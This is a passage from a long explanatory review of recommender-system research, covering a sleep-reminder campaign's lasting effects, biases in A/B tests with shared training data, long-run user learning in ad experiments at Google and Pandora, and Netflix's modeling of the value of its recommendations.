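The weekly analysis shows the uncertainty better, because the daily analysis treats eight days from one person much like single days from eight people, which makes the estimates look too precise. In the weekly analysis, the increase in late-night use is clear throughout, but the increase in total use after the campaign is only just distinguishable from zero.

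These are averages over everyone in each group, including the large majority who never received a reminder. Luo and colleagues also estimated that late-night use rose by 93% among people who received a reminder because of the promotion. That percentage is too high because it compares their increase with the average late-night use of all users, a third of whom had none. The same increase would be about 60% if the people reached were ordinary late-night users, and lower if they were unusually heavy users. Either way, the effect is large for one short video.

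The campaign may have worked as intended on a few people. Among users who hadn't used the app late at night in the week before, late-night use was about 2% lower in the campaign group, but the evidence for this is weak.

### The inaction zone

A platform *explores* when it recommends something partly to find out how people respond. Exploration often reduces engagement at first, as *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) explains, because the platform is showing content it is less sure people will like. Luo and colleagues describe the campaign as *forced exploration*, since it made the recommender show videos that it would otherwise have ranked too low. They think this improved later recommendations in five steps:

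1. The platform underestimates how much some people like celebrity videos, so it shows them few.
2. Those people have few chances to respond to celebrity videos, so the platform learns little about their taste.
3. Changing the recommendations has a cost, such as retraining, so the platform ignores small revisions to its estimate. The range of revisions too small to act on is the *inaction zone*.
4. The campaign produces more informative responses, which push the estimate out of the inaction zone.
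5. The campaign ends, but the platform keeps the new estimate and the recommendations based on it.

In their model, θ is a person's taste for celebrity videos and *m* is the platform's estimate of it, both between 0 and 1. The platform uses *m* as the share of celebrity videos in the feed. People watch more when the feed matches their taste:

match quality = 1 − (θ − *m*)²

After seeing how a person responds, the platform revises its estimate:

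revised estimate = *m* + ω(θ − *m*)

The number ω, between 0 and 1, is larger when the responses are more informative. The platform changes the feed only if the revision exceeds a threshold, Δ, which is higher when changing the feed costs more.

Suppose θ is 0.5, *m* is 0.1 and Δ is 0.1. If ordinary viewing gives an ω of 0.1, the revised estimate is 0.14, and the platform leaves the feed unchanged because the revision of 0.04 is below the threshold. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the revised estimate is 0.3, so the platform changes the feed. Match quality rises from 0.84 to 0.96 and stays there after the campaign ends.

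The model lets the platform infer a person's taste from only one period of ordinary viewing. If the platform in this example combined data from several periods, it would leave the inaction zone after the fourth, even without a campaign. The trap lasts only if ordinary viewing reveals almost nothing about taste or the platform gives old data little weight.

### Was the platform really ignorant?

Users in the control group received an average of about eight celebrity videos a day. The 20% of users with the smallest share of celebrity videos before the campaign received about three a day, assuming a feed of 400 videos a day. The platform already had many chances to observe users' taste for celebrity videos, so one more, even an unusual one, seems unlikely to have revealed much about it. It might have revealed a narrower preference, such as for one celebrity or for videos that address the viewer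 like a friend.

Luo and colleagues tested their account by dividing users into fifths by how much celebrity content the platform had recommended to them before the campaign. They expected the largest changes in the middle, because they thought the platform's data already showed that users at the top liked celebrity videos and probably gave good reason to think that users at the bottom didn't.

In the campaign week, the share of celebrity videos in the feed rose by 1.1% in the second-highest fifth, 1.7% in the middle fifth, 0.6% in the two lowest, and hardly at all in the highest. These are relative changes, so a 1% rise takes a share from 2% to 2.02%. The pattern matches the prediction, but the differences between the fifths are small enough to be due to chance. The prediction also fits awkwardly with the theory. If people stay in the inaction zone because they see too few celebrity videos,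 the platform should have had the most to learn about those who saw the fewest.

### What people received and what they played

To find out where the extra viewing came from, Luo and colleagues split the number of videos people played in each category into two parts:

videos played = videos served × play rate

The platform chooses which videos to serve, and the user decides whether to keep watching. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the campaign group received 6.8% more game videos a day than the control group and played 8.8% more. Most of the increase in plays came from receiving more game videos, and the rest from playing a larger fraction of them.

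The number of videos served depends partly on the user, because an endless feed serves more to anyone who keeps scrolling. Each category's share of the feed is a better measure of the platform's choices. The table shows how these shares changed for some of the 38 categories.

| Category | Usual share of the feed | Relative change in the campaign week | Relative change in the next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
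| Games | 3.9% | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| Anime | 3.2% | +2.2% | +2.5% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.0% | +1.5% | +0.6% |
| Film and television | 9.6% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Music | 3.8% | −1.3% | −1.0% |
| Cars | 2.3% | −1.5% | −1.8% |
| Books | 1.3% | −2.4% | −2.4% |

Games gained far more than celebrity entertainment, which would be surprising if the campaign had revealed a hidden taste for celebrities. Celebrity entertainment's gain also shrank after the campaign, while the gain for games lasted. Of the 28 celebrities, 18 were actors and 11 were singers, yet film and television gained no share and music lost some.

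Luo and colleagues say the effect spread to games because games and celebrity videos appeal to the same people. Before the experiment, they measured how often each category appeared in the feeds of people who especially liked celebrity videos. Categories that scored higher on this measure gained more of the feed. Software that predicts one person's taste from other people's viewing could well move from recommending celebrity videos to recommending games, but this doesn't explain why games gained more than celebrity videos did.

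Time of day might be part of the explanation. The platform uses it when ranking videos, so if late-night feeds contain more games, people who stay up later will receive more games even if the platform has learned nothing new about them. But this effect is probably too small to explain the whole change. If all the extra viewing in the campaign week was at night, games would have to be about four times as common in late-night feeds as in daytime ones.

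### The advertising explanation

A celebrity's reminder to go to sleep could also act as an advertisement for celebrity videos. Luo and colleagues take this possibility seriously because other researchers have found that advertisements can increase interest in related products and continue to have an effect long after a campaign ends.

Play rates rose in 36 of the 38 categories in the campaign week, mostly by less than 1.5%. If the reminders had advertised celebrity content, people should have become more willing to play celebrity videos and others like them, but play rates didn't rise detectably more in categories that appealed to the same people as celebrity videos. Luo and colleagues conclude that the platform probably got better at choosing individual videos within every category.

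A general rise in play rates could have other causes. If people swipe less at 2 a.m. than at noon, more late-night viewing would raise play rates everywhere even if the recommendations hadn't improved. The reminders might also have made people like the platform more. Luo and colleagues say they can't rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because live-stream viewing, which the promotion didn't affect directly, stayed the same.

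They also argue that the campaign was too small to work as advertising, since it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a person receives in a day, and at most one in about 3,200 over the whole campaign. But this argument also counts against their own explanation. If one video is too little to change what a viewer wants, it is hard to see how the platform could learn so much from her response to it. A chain reaction might explain this. She watches the reminder, the platform shows her a similar video, she watches that too, and each view gives the platform stronger evidence of her interests. But a similar chain could also change what she wants.

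### Could the users have learned instead?

Luo and colleagues consider several explanations in which the user changes rather than the recommender. They argue that persuasion, novelty, or drawing people's attention to celebrity content would have short-lived effects, and that habit would make people repeat what they already watched. But they don't consider the consumer-side loop, in which people learn about their own tastes. This loop could make the effects last and spread to similar content.

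Suppose a viewer usually swipes past comedians. One night a comedian tells her to go to bed, and she finds him funny. She now expects to enjoy other comedians more, so she keeps watching when the next one appears, and she still remembers this weeks later. The platform records that she has stopped swiping past comedians and recommends more of them. The retraining that changed her feed was a response to what she had learned.

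The model can't represent this possibility, because it holds the user's taste, θ, fixed. Splitting viewing into videos served and play rates shows that the platform started serving different videos, but not whether it had discovered a taste the user already had or was responding to a new belief.

The play rates are nevertheless evidence against the consumer-side explanation. If people had learned that they liked celebrity videos, they should have become especially willing to play those and similar ones. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the platform served 4.9% more celebrity videos in the campaign week, and the extra ones may have been less appealing than those it would have served anyway. If people played the extra videos only half as often as usual, that alone would lower the play rate by about 2.3%. The play rate rose by 1.2%, so people's willingness to watch any given celebrity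 video might have risen by considerably more.

The shift towards games also fits the consumer-side explanation poorly. Enjoying a celebrity's bedtime message gives a viewer little reason to expect to like game videos more, whereas the platform's software can link the two kinds of video because the same people watch both. In addition, people who already see several celebrity videos a day probably learn little from one more, just as experienced film viewers probably learn little from one more film.

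The platform trains its software on everyone's behaviour, so the campaign group's behaviour probably changed the control group's feeds too. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, found evidence of such a spillover in a live test on another recommender. Luo and colleagues argue that the spillover would make the groups more alike, so the true effects are at least as large as their estimates. They expect it to be small, because only 10% of users were in the campaign group, the promotion changed few videos, the platform updates its software in batches, and each person's recommendations depend mainly on their own history.

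The dependence on people's own histories also limits what can explain the results. If the platform had learned only general lessons, such as that celebrity reminders are popular, it would have applied them to both groups without creating a lasting difference. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) shows in a model that when two algorithms share all their data, the one that explores more gives up immediate performance, while both benefit from what it learns. An experiment can then favour the wrong algorithm. In the sleep-reminder experiment, the group with more exploration used the app *more*, so whatever lasted was probably specific to each person, and could have been in the platform's profile of that person or in the person's own beliefs.

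### How to tell the two loops apart

The answer matters to a platform that wants to undo the damage, since retraining can reset its profiles but not people's beliefs.

Ordinary logs rarely contain the information needed to decide. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) analyses six months of records from a mobile news app that, unusually, asks users about their interests. The records show stated interests, recommendations and clicks separately, but the app keeps only each user's current list of interests. If a user clicks on sports stories and lists sports as an interest, the records may not show whether she listed it before or after the app started recommending them.

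The best test would be a second experiment after the campaign. The platform would randomly choose half of the campaign group and half of the control group, and base those people's recommendations only on what it knew about them on 28 April, the day before the campaign began. It would then compare late-night use between the campaign and control groups under each kind of feed.

| Feed after the campaign | If only the platform had learned | If only users had learned |
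|---|---|---|
| Uses all the data | The campaign group still watches more | The campaign group still watches more |
| Uses only data from before the campaign | The difference disappears | The campaign group still watches more, though perhaps by less |

If both had learned, the difference would shrink but not disappear. The platform would have to keep the old profiles fixed throughout the test. Otherwise, the recommender would soon learn the new tastes of people who had changed their minds, and the effects of the loops would mix again.

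A simpler version would turn off personalised recommendations for some people in both groups. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, already has a setting for this. In *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), researchers paid some Douyin users to turn personalisation off for four weeks, and those users then used the app less than a control group. Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025), in *Information Nudge and Its Effects on Douyin's Disabling Personalized Recommendation Algorithm Function*, registered a pilot experiment to see whether telling people about the possible benefits of turning personalisation off would persuade them to do it. To test the two loops, the platform would have to assign the setting at random, because people who choose to turn personalisation off may differ from those who don't.

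Direct evidence about users would help too. The platform could ask people before and after the campaign how much they expected to enjoy certain kinds of video, as Aridor and colleagues did with films, and check whether they searched for the celebrities. Searching for a celebrity is a better sign of changed beliefs than watching a video the platform has already put on the screen, although a changed feed could still have prompted the search.

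### What one week would have missed

The campaign raised the share of people who received a reminder from 2.3% to 18.5%, so by that measure alone it would have looked like a success. Measuring late-night use for one week would have been enough to show that it had backfired. One week would also have been long enough to detect most of the change in the feed, because games had already gained as much in the campaign week as they did on average over the next eight.

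But measuring only the campaign week would have greatly understated the extra viewing. When the weekly estimates are added up, that week accounts for only about a quarter of the extra late-night use over the nine weeks. The true fraction may be smaller, because late-night use was still higher in week eight, when the measurements stopped. Viewing did not return to normal as soon as the campaign ended, as a platform that stopped it after seeing the first week's results might have expected. The nine-week record does not show whether deleting the campaign data would have brought viewing back down.

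## A/B tests with shared training data and with users who learn

The platform behind the sleep reminders ran a standard A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a system and compares the outcomes. Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, but platforms usually train both versions on data pooled from all users, so each group's behavior can affect the recommendations the other group sees. Most tests also end within days or weeks, before users have finished adjusting to the new policy.

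### How one recommender can help its rival

Suppose a film site tests a new recommender that shows more unfamiliar films. Users who get the new recommender sit through some bad films, and the site learns from their reactions which unfamiliar films are good. The old recommender retrains on the same data, so its users get the good films without the bad ones. As a result, the old recommender performs better in the test than it would on its own.

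Brennan and colleagues call this *symbiosis bias*. The company wants to compare giving everyone the new recommender with giving everyone the old one. In either case, the recommender would train only on data influenced by its own recommendations. A good test should therefore preserve each recommender's effect on its own training data but remove its effect on the other's.

In their model, the outcome for a user depends on three things:

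outcome for user *i* = β + δ*M* + the sum over other users *j* of *w*ᵢⱼγ

Here β is how well the user's recommender performs without other people's data, *M* is the number of items in the catalogue, and δ is how much the recommender gains from each item. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is larger when user *j*'s behaviour is more informative about what user *i* would like. The value of the data, γ, depends on which recommender produced it and which one is trained on it.

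Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the old recommender scores 10 and the new one 9 before either learns from other users' data. Data produced entirely by the old recommender would add 2 points to either score, and data produced entirely by the new one would add 5.

| | Old recommender | New recommender | Measured advantage of the new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the same recommender | 12 | 14 | +2 |
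| Ordinary test, half the users each | 13.5 | 12.5 | −1 |
| Test with training data kept apart | 11 | 11.5 | +0.5 |
| Test with similar users assigned together | 12.3 | 13.7 | +1.4 |

The ordinary A/B test picks the wrong recommender. Both recommenders learn from the same mixture of data, which adds 3.5 points to each, so the difference between their results doesn't reflect the better data that the new one produces.

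### Three ways to separate the groups

The last two rows of the table show two of the three designs that Brennan and colleagues compared. In a *data-diverted* test, each recommender trains only on data from its own users. In the example, each has half the usual data and so gains only half as much from learning. The problem is worse when the groups are unequal, since a recommender tested on 5% of users is compared with one trained on the other 95%. A company can avoid the imbalance by comparing two groups of equal size and excluding everyone else, but then both recommenders have little data.

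In a *cluster-randomised* test, the company assigns each group of similar users to a single recommender, so that most of the data relevant to a user (90%, the example assumes) comes from people with the same recommender. Neither recommender loses any data, but the results are less precise because there are fewer clusters than users to randomise.

In a *user-corpus co-diverted* test, the company splits both the users and the catalogue, and each group sees only its own half of the items. This separates the groups most thoroughly, but it penalises a recommender that makes good use of a large catalogue. Suppose the full catalogue accounts for 4 of the new recommender's 9 points and 2 of the old one's 10. Halving the catalogue removes 2 points from the new recommender and 1 from the old one, so the new recommender's measured advantage falls from +0.5 to −0.5, which is again the wrong answer.

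Brennan and colleagues also simulated these designs with 100 users, 1,000 items and four recommenders. All three designs reduced the bias. In the main comparison, unlike in the invented example, splitting both users and items worked best and clustering worst. A company therefore can't assume that one design is always better. Clustering, however, did not introduce a new bias in the opposite direction. In the worst cases, an ordinary test made users appear to take up a recommender's suggestions nearly ten times as often as they really did.

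The field evidence comes from a test on a large commercial recommender that assigned whole countries to either the old or the new version. The new version displayed recently published content more prominently. Users in the control countries also engaged more with recent content if their interests overlapped more with those of users in the treated countries. In the treated countries, the overlap made almost no difference. One would expect this if the new version was exploring and the old one was benefiting from the results.

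The evidence is a correlation based on changes from before the test, and Brennan and colleagues say it isn't fully rigorous. People may also share links across countries with similar interests, which could spread recent content without any retraining. Still, the correlation suggests that even assigning whole countries to groups doesn't completely separate them.

### Reweighting the data instead of splitting it

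Keeping the data apart is wasteful when the two recommenders mostly show people the same things. Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, proposes training each recommender on all the data but giving more weight to records that its own group was likely to produce:

1. A separate model estimates the probability, *G*, that a record with given features came from the new recommender's group.
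2. The new recommender gives that record a weight of *G*/*p*, where *p* is the share of users in its group.
3. The old recommender gives it a weight of (1 − *G*)/(1 − *p*).

If users are split equally and 70% of the records for long videos come from the new recommender's group, each of those records has a weight of 1.4 for the new recommender and 0.6 for the old one. When the two groups produce identical data, every weight is 1, so weighting doesn't change the training data for either recommender.

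Si tested this in a simulated video app that ranked videos by predicted viewing time plus α times the predicted chance that the user would finish the video. The test compared α = 10 with α = 9, which favours long videos slightly more. The table shows the average error in the estimated effect on the share of short videos, with the standard deviation across 100 simulated tests in brackets. The last column comes from tests of two identical recommenders, where a correct significance test would report a difference about 5% of the time.

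| Training during the test | Error with 50% of users on the new version | Error with 20% | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | +1.8 points (0.2) | +1.7 points (0.2) | 4% |
| No retraining | +1.1 points (0.1) | +1.3 points (0.1) | 6% |
| Separate data | −0.3 points (1.5) | −1.9 points (2.0) | 94% |
| Weighted data | +0.2 points (0.4) | +0.2 points (0.4) | 45% |

Weighting had the smallest average error, but both weighting and separate training produced too many false alarms. For viewing time and finishing rates, the false alarm rate was about 10% with weighting and at least 60% with separate training. A likely reason is that two separately trained models come to differ by chance, and each model affects everyone in its group. The usual significance test treats users as independent, so it underestimates the uncertainty. A company that separates its training data therefore needs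 a different significance test, which Si leaves to future work.

Brennan and colleagues object that the weights may be hard to estimate on a real platform. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule for online advertising, where a model chooses an advertisement and bids for the space to show it. The new model trains on a record from the other model only if it would have ranked the same advertisement highly enough and wouldn't have bid much less. In a live test, some versions of this filter kept costs and click rates closer to those of a model trained without interference than pooling or separating the data did. The best cut-offs depended on the setting, so a company would have to find its own.

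### When the wrong recommender wins

Companies often need to know only which recommender is better, not by how much. Li and colleagues found that a test with shared data still ranks two recommenders correctly if the worse one is worse because it explores too much, but can rank them incorrectly if the reason is that it explores too little.

Suppose a site recommends one of two cleaning companies, a good one that satisfies 80% of its customers and a bad one that satisfies 20%. A *greedy* recommender tries each company once and from then on always recommends the one with the better average rating. There is a 4% chance that the good company disappoints its first customer and the bad one pleases its first. The recommender will then recommend the bad company forever, because the bad company's average can never fall to zero and the good company's average, with no new customers, stays at zero.

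If the greedy recommender shares data with one that explores, the exploring recommender's users keep trying the good company, and their ratings correct the greedy recommender's mistake. Li and colleagues measured each recommender's *regret*, the satisfaction it loses compared with always recommending the best company. A greedy recommender's regret grows in proportion to the number of users, *T*, when it runs alone. With shared data, its regret stays below a fixed limit, while the regret of even a well-tuned exploring recommender grows at least as fast as log *T*. The greedy recommender therefore wins the test, although it would do much worse if it served every user.

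Shared training data doesn't fix the problem of a recommender that explores too much, because it keeps exploring however much data its rival supplies. It therefore loses the A/B test, which is the correct result.

Companies usually don't know in advance which case they are in, so Li and colleagues suggest tracking average satisfaction across *all* users as a company moves more of them to the apparent winner. If satisfaction falls, the winner may have been relying on its rival's exploration. The fall may not appear until the rival has very few users left, so a company that stops at an equal split could miss it. Seasonal changes could also hide the fall or cause a similar one.

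Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe the opposite error at the games platform Roblox. Changes to the ranking algorithm produced small gains in tests and consistently larger gains after launch. A new thumbnail format had no clear effect in tests but a positive one after launch. They argue that a new version tested on few users is at a disadvantage because the old version produces most of the training data. But creators also updated their thumbnails to suit the new format once it was widely available, so shared data can't fully explain the thumbnail result. Since shared data can bias a test towards either version, a company can't add a standard correction to its test results.

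### Google's users learned which advertisements to ignore

Separating the training data does not account for changes in users' own behaviour. The best-known work on this problem comes from Google's search advertising. People who click on several useless advertisements become less likely to click on the next one, an effect called *ads blindness*. Good advertisements have the opposite effect, called *ads sightedness*. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain how they measured this learning separately from users' immediate response.

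Running a test for longer wasn't enough to measure learning, because the immediate effect of a change varied with the season and with other updates to the search engine. This variation could be larger than the effect of learning. The researchers found it practically impossible to correct for it with statistical models, so they changed the experiment in two ways.

One method was to add a *post-period*. After the two groups had seen different versions for some time, Google showed both the same version. Any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from their earlier experience. But the researchers could not measure this effect until the end, often after several months.

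The other was to run a second experiment in which Google picked different users every day from a large pool that otherwise saw the ordinary version. On any given day, these users and the long-term test group saw the same new version, but only the long-term group was used to it. The difference between the two groups showed how much the long-term group had learned. Google identified users by cookies, small files stored in their browsers, so the researchers called this a *cookie-day* experiment.

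They tracked ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. In each case, users' willingness to click moved gradually to a new level, roughly following the same kind of curve:

learning after *t* days = final amount of learning × (1 − e^(−*kt*))

The rate *k* was about the same for all ten changes, but the final amount differed. According to the full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), that amount depended on the quality of the advertisements people had seen or clicked on, including the pages the advertisements led to.

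Short-run revenue can mislead because users take time to learn. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company shows 10% more advertisements and people immediately click on each one 4% less often. Revenue rises by 5.6%. If people then learn to click a further 7% less often, revenue ends up 1.8% below where it started, but a one-week test would have shown a gain.

Hohnhold and colleagues concluded that showing more advertisements does not necessarily make more money in the long run. In 2011, Google changed how it ranked advertisements to account for their long-term effect on users. It also cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search page by about half over two years, which the researchers say was good for both users and the business.

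### How long is long enough?

Google's studies usually ran for about three months. An experiment at the music service Pandora suggests that this can be too short. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, randomly assigned nearly 35 million listeners to different amounts of advertising for 21 months, from 2014 to 2016. The nine test groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 advertisements an hour on average.

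In the final month, the group with the most advertising listened for 2.9% fewer hours than the control group, and the group with the least advertising listened for 1.8% more. These differences grew for a year and levelled off after 12 to 15 months. A 1% increase in advertising reduced listening by about 0.02% at first and by 0.07% by the end. A test lasting a month or two could have underestimated the long-run effect by a factor of three.

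More than 80% of the lost listening came from people using Pandora on fewer days or giving it up, so measuring session length would have missed most of it. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, a later Pandora experiment with over seven million users, also found that listening took more than a year to settle while paid subscriptions took less than six months, so the right length for a test depends on what it measures.

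Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, used a method like Google's and found that the additional effect of learning over three months was much smaller than the immediate effect. But most of the learning effects were still changing when they reported their results, and less active members took longer to adjust.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports on a Spotify experiment in which personalised podcast recommendations had large effects that shrank quickly or disappeared once the experiment ended. In the following months, Spotify changed how prominently it displayed podcasts, which may have made lasting effects harder to detect, but it did so for both groups. The effects of the sleep reminders, by contrast, lasted at least eight weeks, which suggests that carry-over has to be measured for each policy.

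*Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a paper from Microsoft, presents a newer method that needs no second experiment. It uses *difference-in-differences*, tracking how the gap between the test and control groups changes over time. A shrinking gap may mean that the novelty has worn off, while a growing gap may mean that users needed time to get used to the change. The method is easier to use than the experimental one and detects smaller effects, but other changes over time can be mistaken for learning. Hohnhold and colleagues added their extra experiments to avoid this problem.

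### Learning about films and learning about the recommender

These experiments show that people keep adjusting for months, but not that they learn about similar goods. Google's users learned whether its advertisements were worth clicking on. Pandora's listeners learned how much advertising they had to put up with, and some may just have lost the habit of listening.

A viewer who enjoys *John Wick* after seeing it in the top row may expect more from other thrillers, such as *The Equalizer*, and may also trust the top row more. Her higher expectations affect her choice of thrillers even when a friend suggests them or she finds them on another site. Her trust in the top row affects how she responds to anything shown there, including *Lady Bird*, but not what she thinks of thrillers in general.

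A post-period could help distinguish a change in beliefs about films from a change in trust in the recommender. If the test group searches for more thrillers without prompting, its beliefs about thrillers have probably changed. If it accepts more recommendations of every kind, it probably trusts the recommender more. A platform that promotes its own films could move the two beliefs in opposite directions.

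On a personalised platform, the two groups can still get different recommendations during a post-period, as with the sleep reminders, because the platform has learned about them too. This weakness was less important for Google's advertisements.

### Which test captures which loop

| Test | Effects of users' changed beliefs | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Short test with pooled data | Mostly missed | Each recommender learns from the other's users |
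| Long test with pooled data and fixed groups | Captured | Each recommender still learns from the other's users |
| Short test with separate data | Mostly missed | Kept apart, but each recommender has less |
| Switching everyone back and forth | Carried into the next period | Data from one period can train the other recommender in the next |
| Long test with separate data and fixed groups | Captured | Kept apart, but each recommender has less |

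Running a test for longer doesn't remove symbiosis bias. The scores in the earlier example are the ones the two recommenders eventually settle at, so an ordinary test would still favour the wrong recommender after a year. Separating the training data doesn't solve the problem of slow learning either, because all users' beliefs on the first day of a test still come from the old policy.

A *switchback* test switches everyone between two policies, which avoids having two groups at the same time, but beliefs don't switch back with the policy. Suppose that promoting thrillers raises viewing by 4 films per hundred users immediately, and by another 2 once people have learned to like them. If the platform switches every week and beliefs change slowly, beliefs will settle about halfway, and learning will add about 1 film per hundred users in both kinds of week. The test will show an effect of 4, although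 permanent promotion would have an effect of 6. Randomising films within each person, as in the MovieLens experiment, has a similar problem, since what a person learns from a recommended film also affects her viewing of the films it is compared with.

The two loops can also interfere with each other in a long test. As the test group learns to like thrillers, it watches more of them, and a recommender trained on pooled data may start recommending thrillers to the control group. The control group then learns to like them too. The difference between the groups could shrink even as the promotion's effect on both groups grows.

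A long test with fixed groups and separate data avoids this, but it means training each recommender on a fraction of the users for months. Few companies could do that for every change they want to test. Google reduced its need for long studies by using a small number of them to build a model that predicted long-run effects from early measures, mainly ad quality. A film platform could try the same, but it would need an early sign that viewers' expectations of similar films were changing, and ordinary viewing records don't contain one.

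## Netflix: estimating what a different recommender would do

A company can avoid a long test by estimating how people would respond to a recommender without deploying it. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) did this for Netflix in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*. They fitted a model of viewers' choices to real viewing records, then used it to estimate how much people would watch if they were shown different recommendations. Their 2026 revision left the main figures unchanged.

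Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, report that about 80% of Netflix viewing comes from recommendations. That figure doesn't measure the recommender's value, because people might have found many of the same titles without it. Their own study is a large experiment on recent improvements to the recommender.

Five of the first paper's six authors were Netflix employees with a financial stake in the company, and Aridor was a paid contractor. The second paper's authors were all Netflix employees while they worked on it.

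### How the model predicts a choice

Each day, a viewer in the model watches one title or nothing. The value of title *j* to viewer *i* on day *t* is:

value = *A*ᵢₜ · *B*ⱼ + recommendation bonus + chance

As in matrix factorisation, *B*ⱼ is a list of numbers for the title and *A*ᵢₜ is a list for the viewer, in this case for her taste that day. Combining the two gives how much the title appeals to her when it isn't recommended. The researchers estimated the titles' numbers from people's choices instead of from genre or cast. The results look sensible, as the closest matches for the dating show *Love Is Blind* include *Married at First Sight*, and the action film *Faster* is among the least similar titles.

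The bonus depends on the title and on where it appears on the home page, such as the large banner at the top or the first five places in the first five rows. It doesn't depend on the viewer. The chance term covers everything else that affects a choice, and with the standard assumption about it, the probabilities are:

chance of watching *j* = *e*^(*v*ⱼ) / (1 + the sum of *e*^*v* over all titles)

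Here *v* is the value without the chance term, and the 1 stands for watching nothing.

A small neural network computes the viewer's taste, *A*ᵢₜ, from her viewing history alone. It takes the titles she has watched, in order, gives each a weight, and combines them. The researchers therefore don't have to estimate a separate taste for each of about two million people, and two viewers with the same history have the same predicted taste.

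### Separating the recommendation from the taste

Like MovieLens, Netflix recommends titles mostly to people who are likely to watch them anyway, so the researchers needed some random variation in what people saw. Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026) explains that the company routinely randomises parts of the home page to learn what people like. If two viewers have similar histories and only one happens to see a thriller near the top, researchers can estimate the bonus from the difference in what they watch. The random placement also makes one of them more likely to have watched the thriller, so their later choices help researchers estimate the effect of past viewing.

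The researchers used 35 days of US viewing from February and March 2025, covering about 7,000 titles. Only part of the variation in recommendations was random, but they fitted the model to all of it. If the recommender uses information about a viewer that isn't in her viewing history, such as her searches, the model may attribute some viewing to the bonus when it came from her taste, which would overstate the value of recommendations.

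Zielnicki and colleagues checked the model using a separate experiment with a control group and eight test groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, each test group saw more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows. Other titles appeared less often because space on the page is limited.

The researchers then calculated *diversion ratios*, the shares of the promoted titles' extra views that came from each alternative. If the promoted titles gain 100 views, one drama loses 20, and 30 of the new views come from people who would otherwise have watched nothing, the diversion ratio is 0.2 for the drama and 0.3 for watching nothing. The researchers fitted the model to the control group alone and used it to predict the ratios in the test groups. The predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ratios and explained 73% of their variation.

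This is good evidence that the model captures what people watch instead when the home page changes a little. Replacing the whole recommender is a much larger change, and the experiment was short compared with the year or more that Pandora's listeners took to adjust to advertising.

### Three replacements

Zielnicki and colleagues simulated three replacements for Netflix's recommender, keeping the number of recommendations the same and leaving out titles a viewer had already watched. *Engagement* is the chance that a viewer watches something on a given day. The *Herfindahl–Hirschman index* (HHI) measures how concentrated viewing is. It is the sum of the squares of each title's share of viewing, so it would be 0.1 if ten titles each had a tenth of the viewing.

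| Replacement | Engagement | HHI | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

The model predicts that with random recommendations, people would still watch something on 84% as many days as they do with the current recommender. Viewing under the current recommender is almost as spread out as it would be with random recommendations, and far more spread out than it would be with the other two recommenders.

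Matrix factorisation represents the technology of about 2015, but the researchers used a basic, untuned version. A carefully tuned one would probably lose less than 4%. The researchers also found that different assumptions about where titles appear on the page could significantly change the size of the effects but not the ranking of the algorithms, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

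### Exposure and targeting

The researchers also asked why people are so much more likely to watch a title when Netflix recommends it to them. They compared viewers who received a recommendation for a title with average viewers who did not, and divided the difference in viewing into three parts:

| Part | What it measures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The targeted viewers were more likely to watch the title anyway | 51.3% |
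| Exposure | Recommending a title to an average viewer makes her more likely to watch it | 6.8% |
| Targeting | The recommendation has a larger effect on the targeted viewers | 41.9% |

A recommendation roughly triples an average viewer's chance of watching a title. If it raises that chance from 1 to 3 in 1,000, these shares imply that it raises a targeted viewer's chance from about 16 to about 30 in 1,000. Exposure accounts for 2 of the additional 14 in 1,000, and targeting accounts for the other 12. With matrix factorisation, the three parts would be nearly equal.

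"Exposure" here includes any information that the recommendation conveys, whereas the MovieLens experiment measured attention separately. The small share for exposure therefore doesn't show that attention matters little.

The share attributed to targeting also depends on the form of the model. The bonus for a title in a given position is the same for every viewer, but it adds more percentage points for viewers who were already more likely to watch. A bonus that triples the odds raises a chance of 0.1% to 0.3%, and a chance of 2% to 5.8%. The targeting effect therefore comes from differences in how likely viewers already were to watch, not from some viewers being more attentive to recommendations or learning more from them.

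Anand and Shachar (2011), in *Advertising, the matchmaker*, modeled network television and separated the direct effect of an advertisement for a show from its effect through information. They found that an informative advertisement can make someone *less* likely to watch, presumably because she learns that the show isn't for her. A bonus that is the same for everyone can't represent an advertisement that attracts some viewers and puts off others.

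### Sixty days of real improvements

The other Netflix study tested real changes to the recommender in an experiment on 8,559,252 subscribers from February to April 2025. Some subscribers kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while others received every improvement released over 60 days. The improvements were routine, such as changing how much weight the software gave to plays and ratings, and none was meant to favour titles at any particular level of popularity.

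Aridor and colleagues divided titles by how often people played them. The top 5% were "superstars", the bottom half were the "long tail", and the rest were the "middle tail". The improvements shifted both recommendations and viewing from superstars to the middle tail, with little change in the long tail.

| Outcome | Effect of the improvements |
|---|---|
| Concentration of recommendations (HHI) | −5.7% |
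| Concentration of plays (HHI) | −1.2% |
| Hours watched | +0.37% |
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
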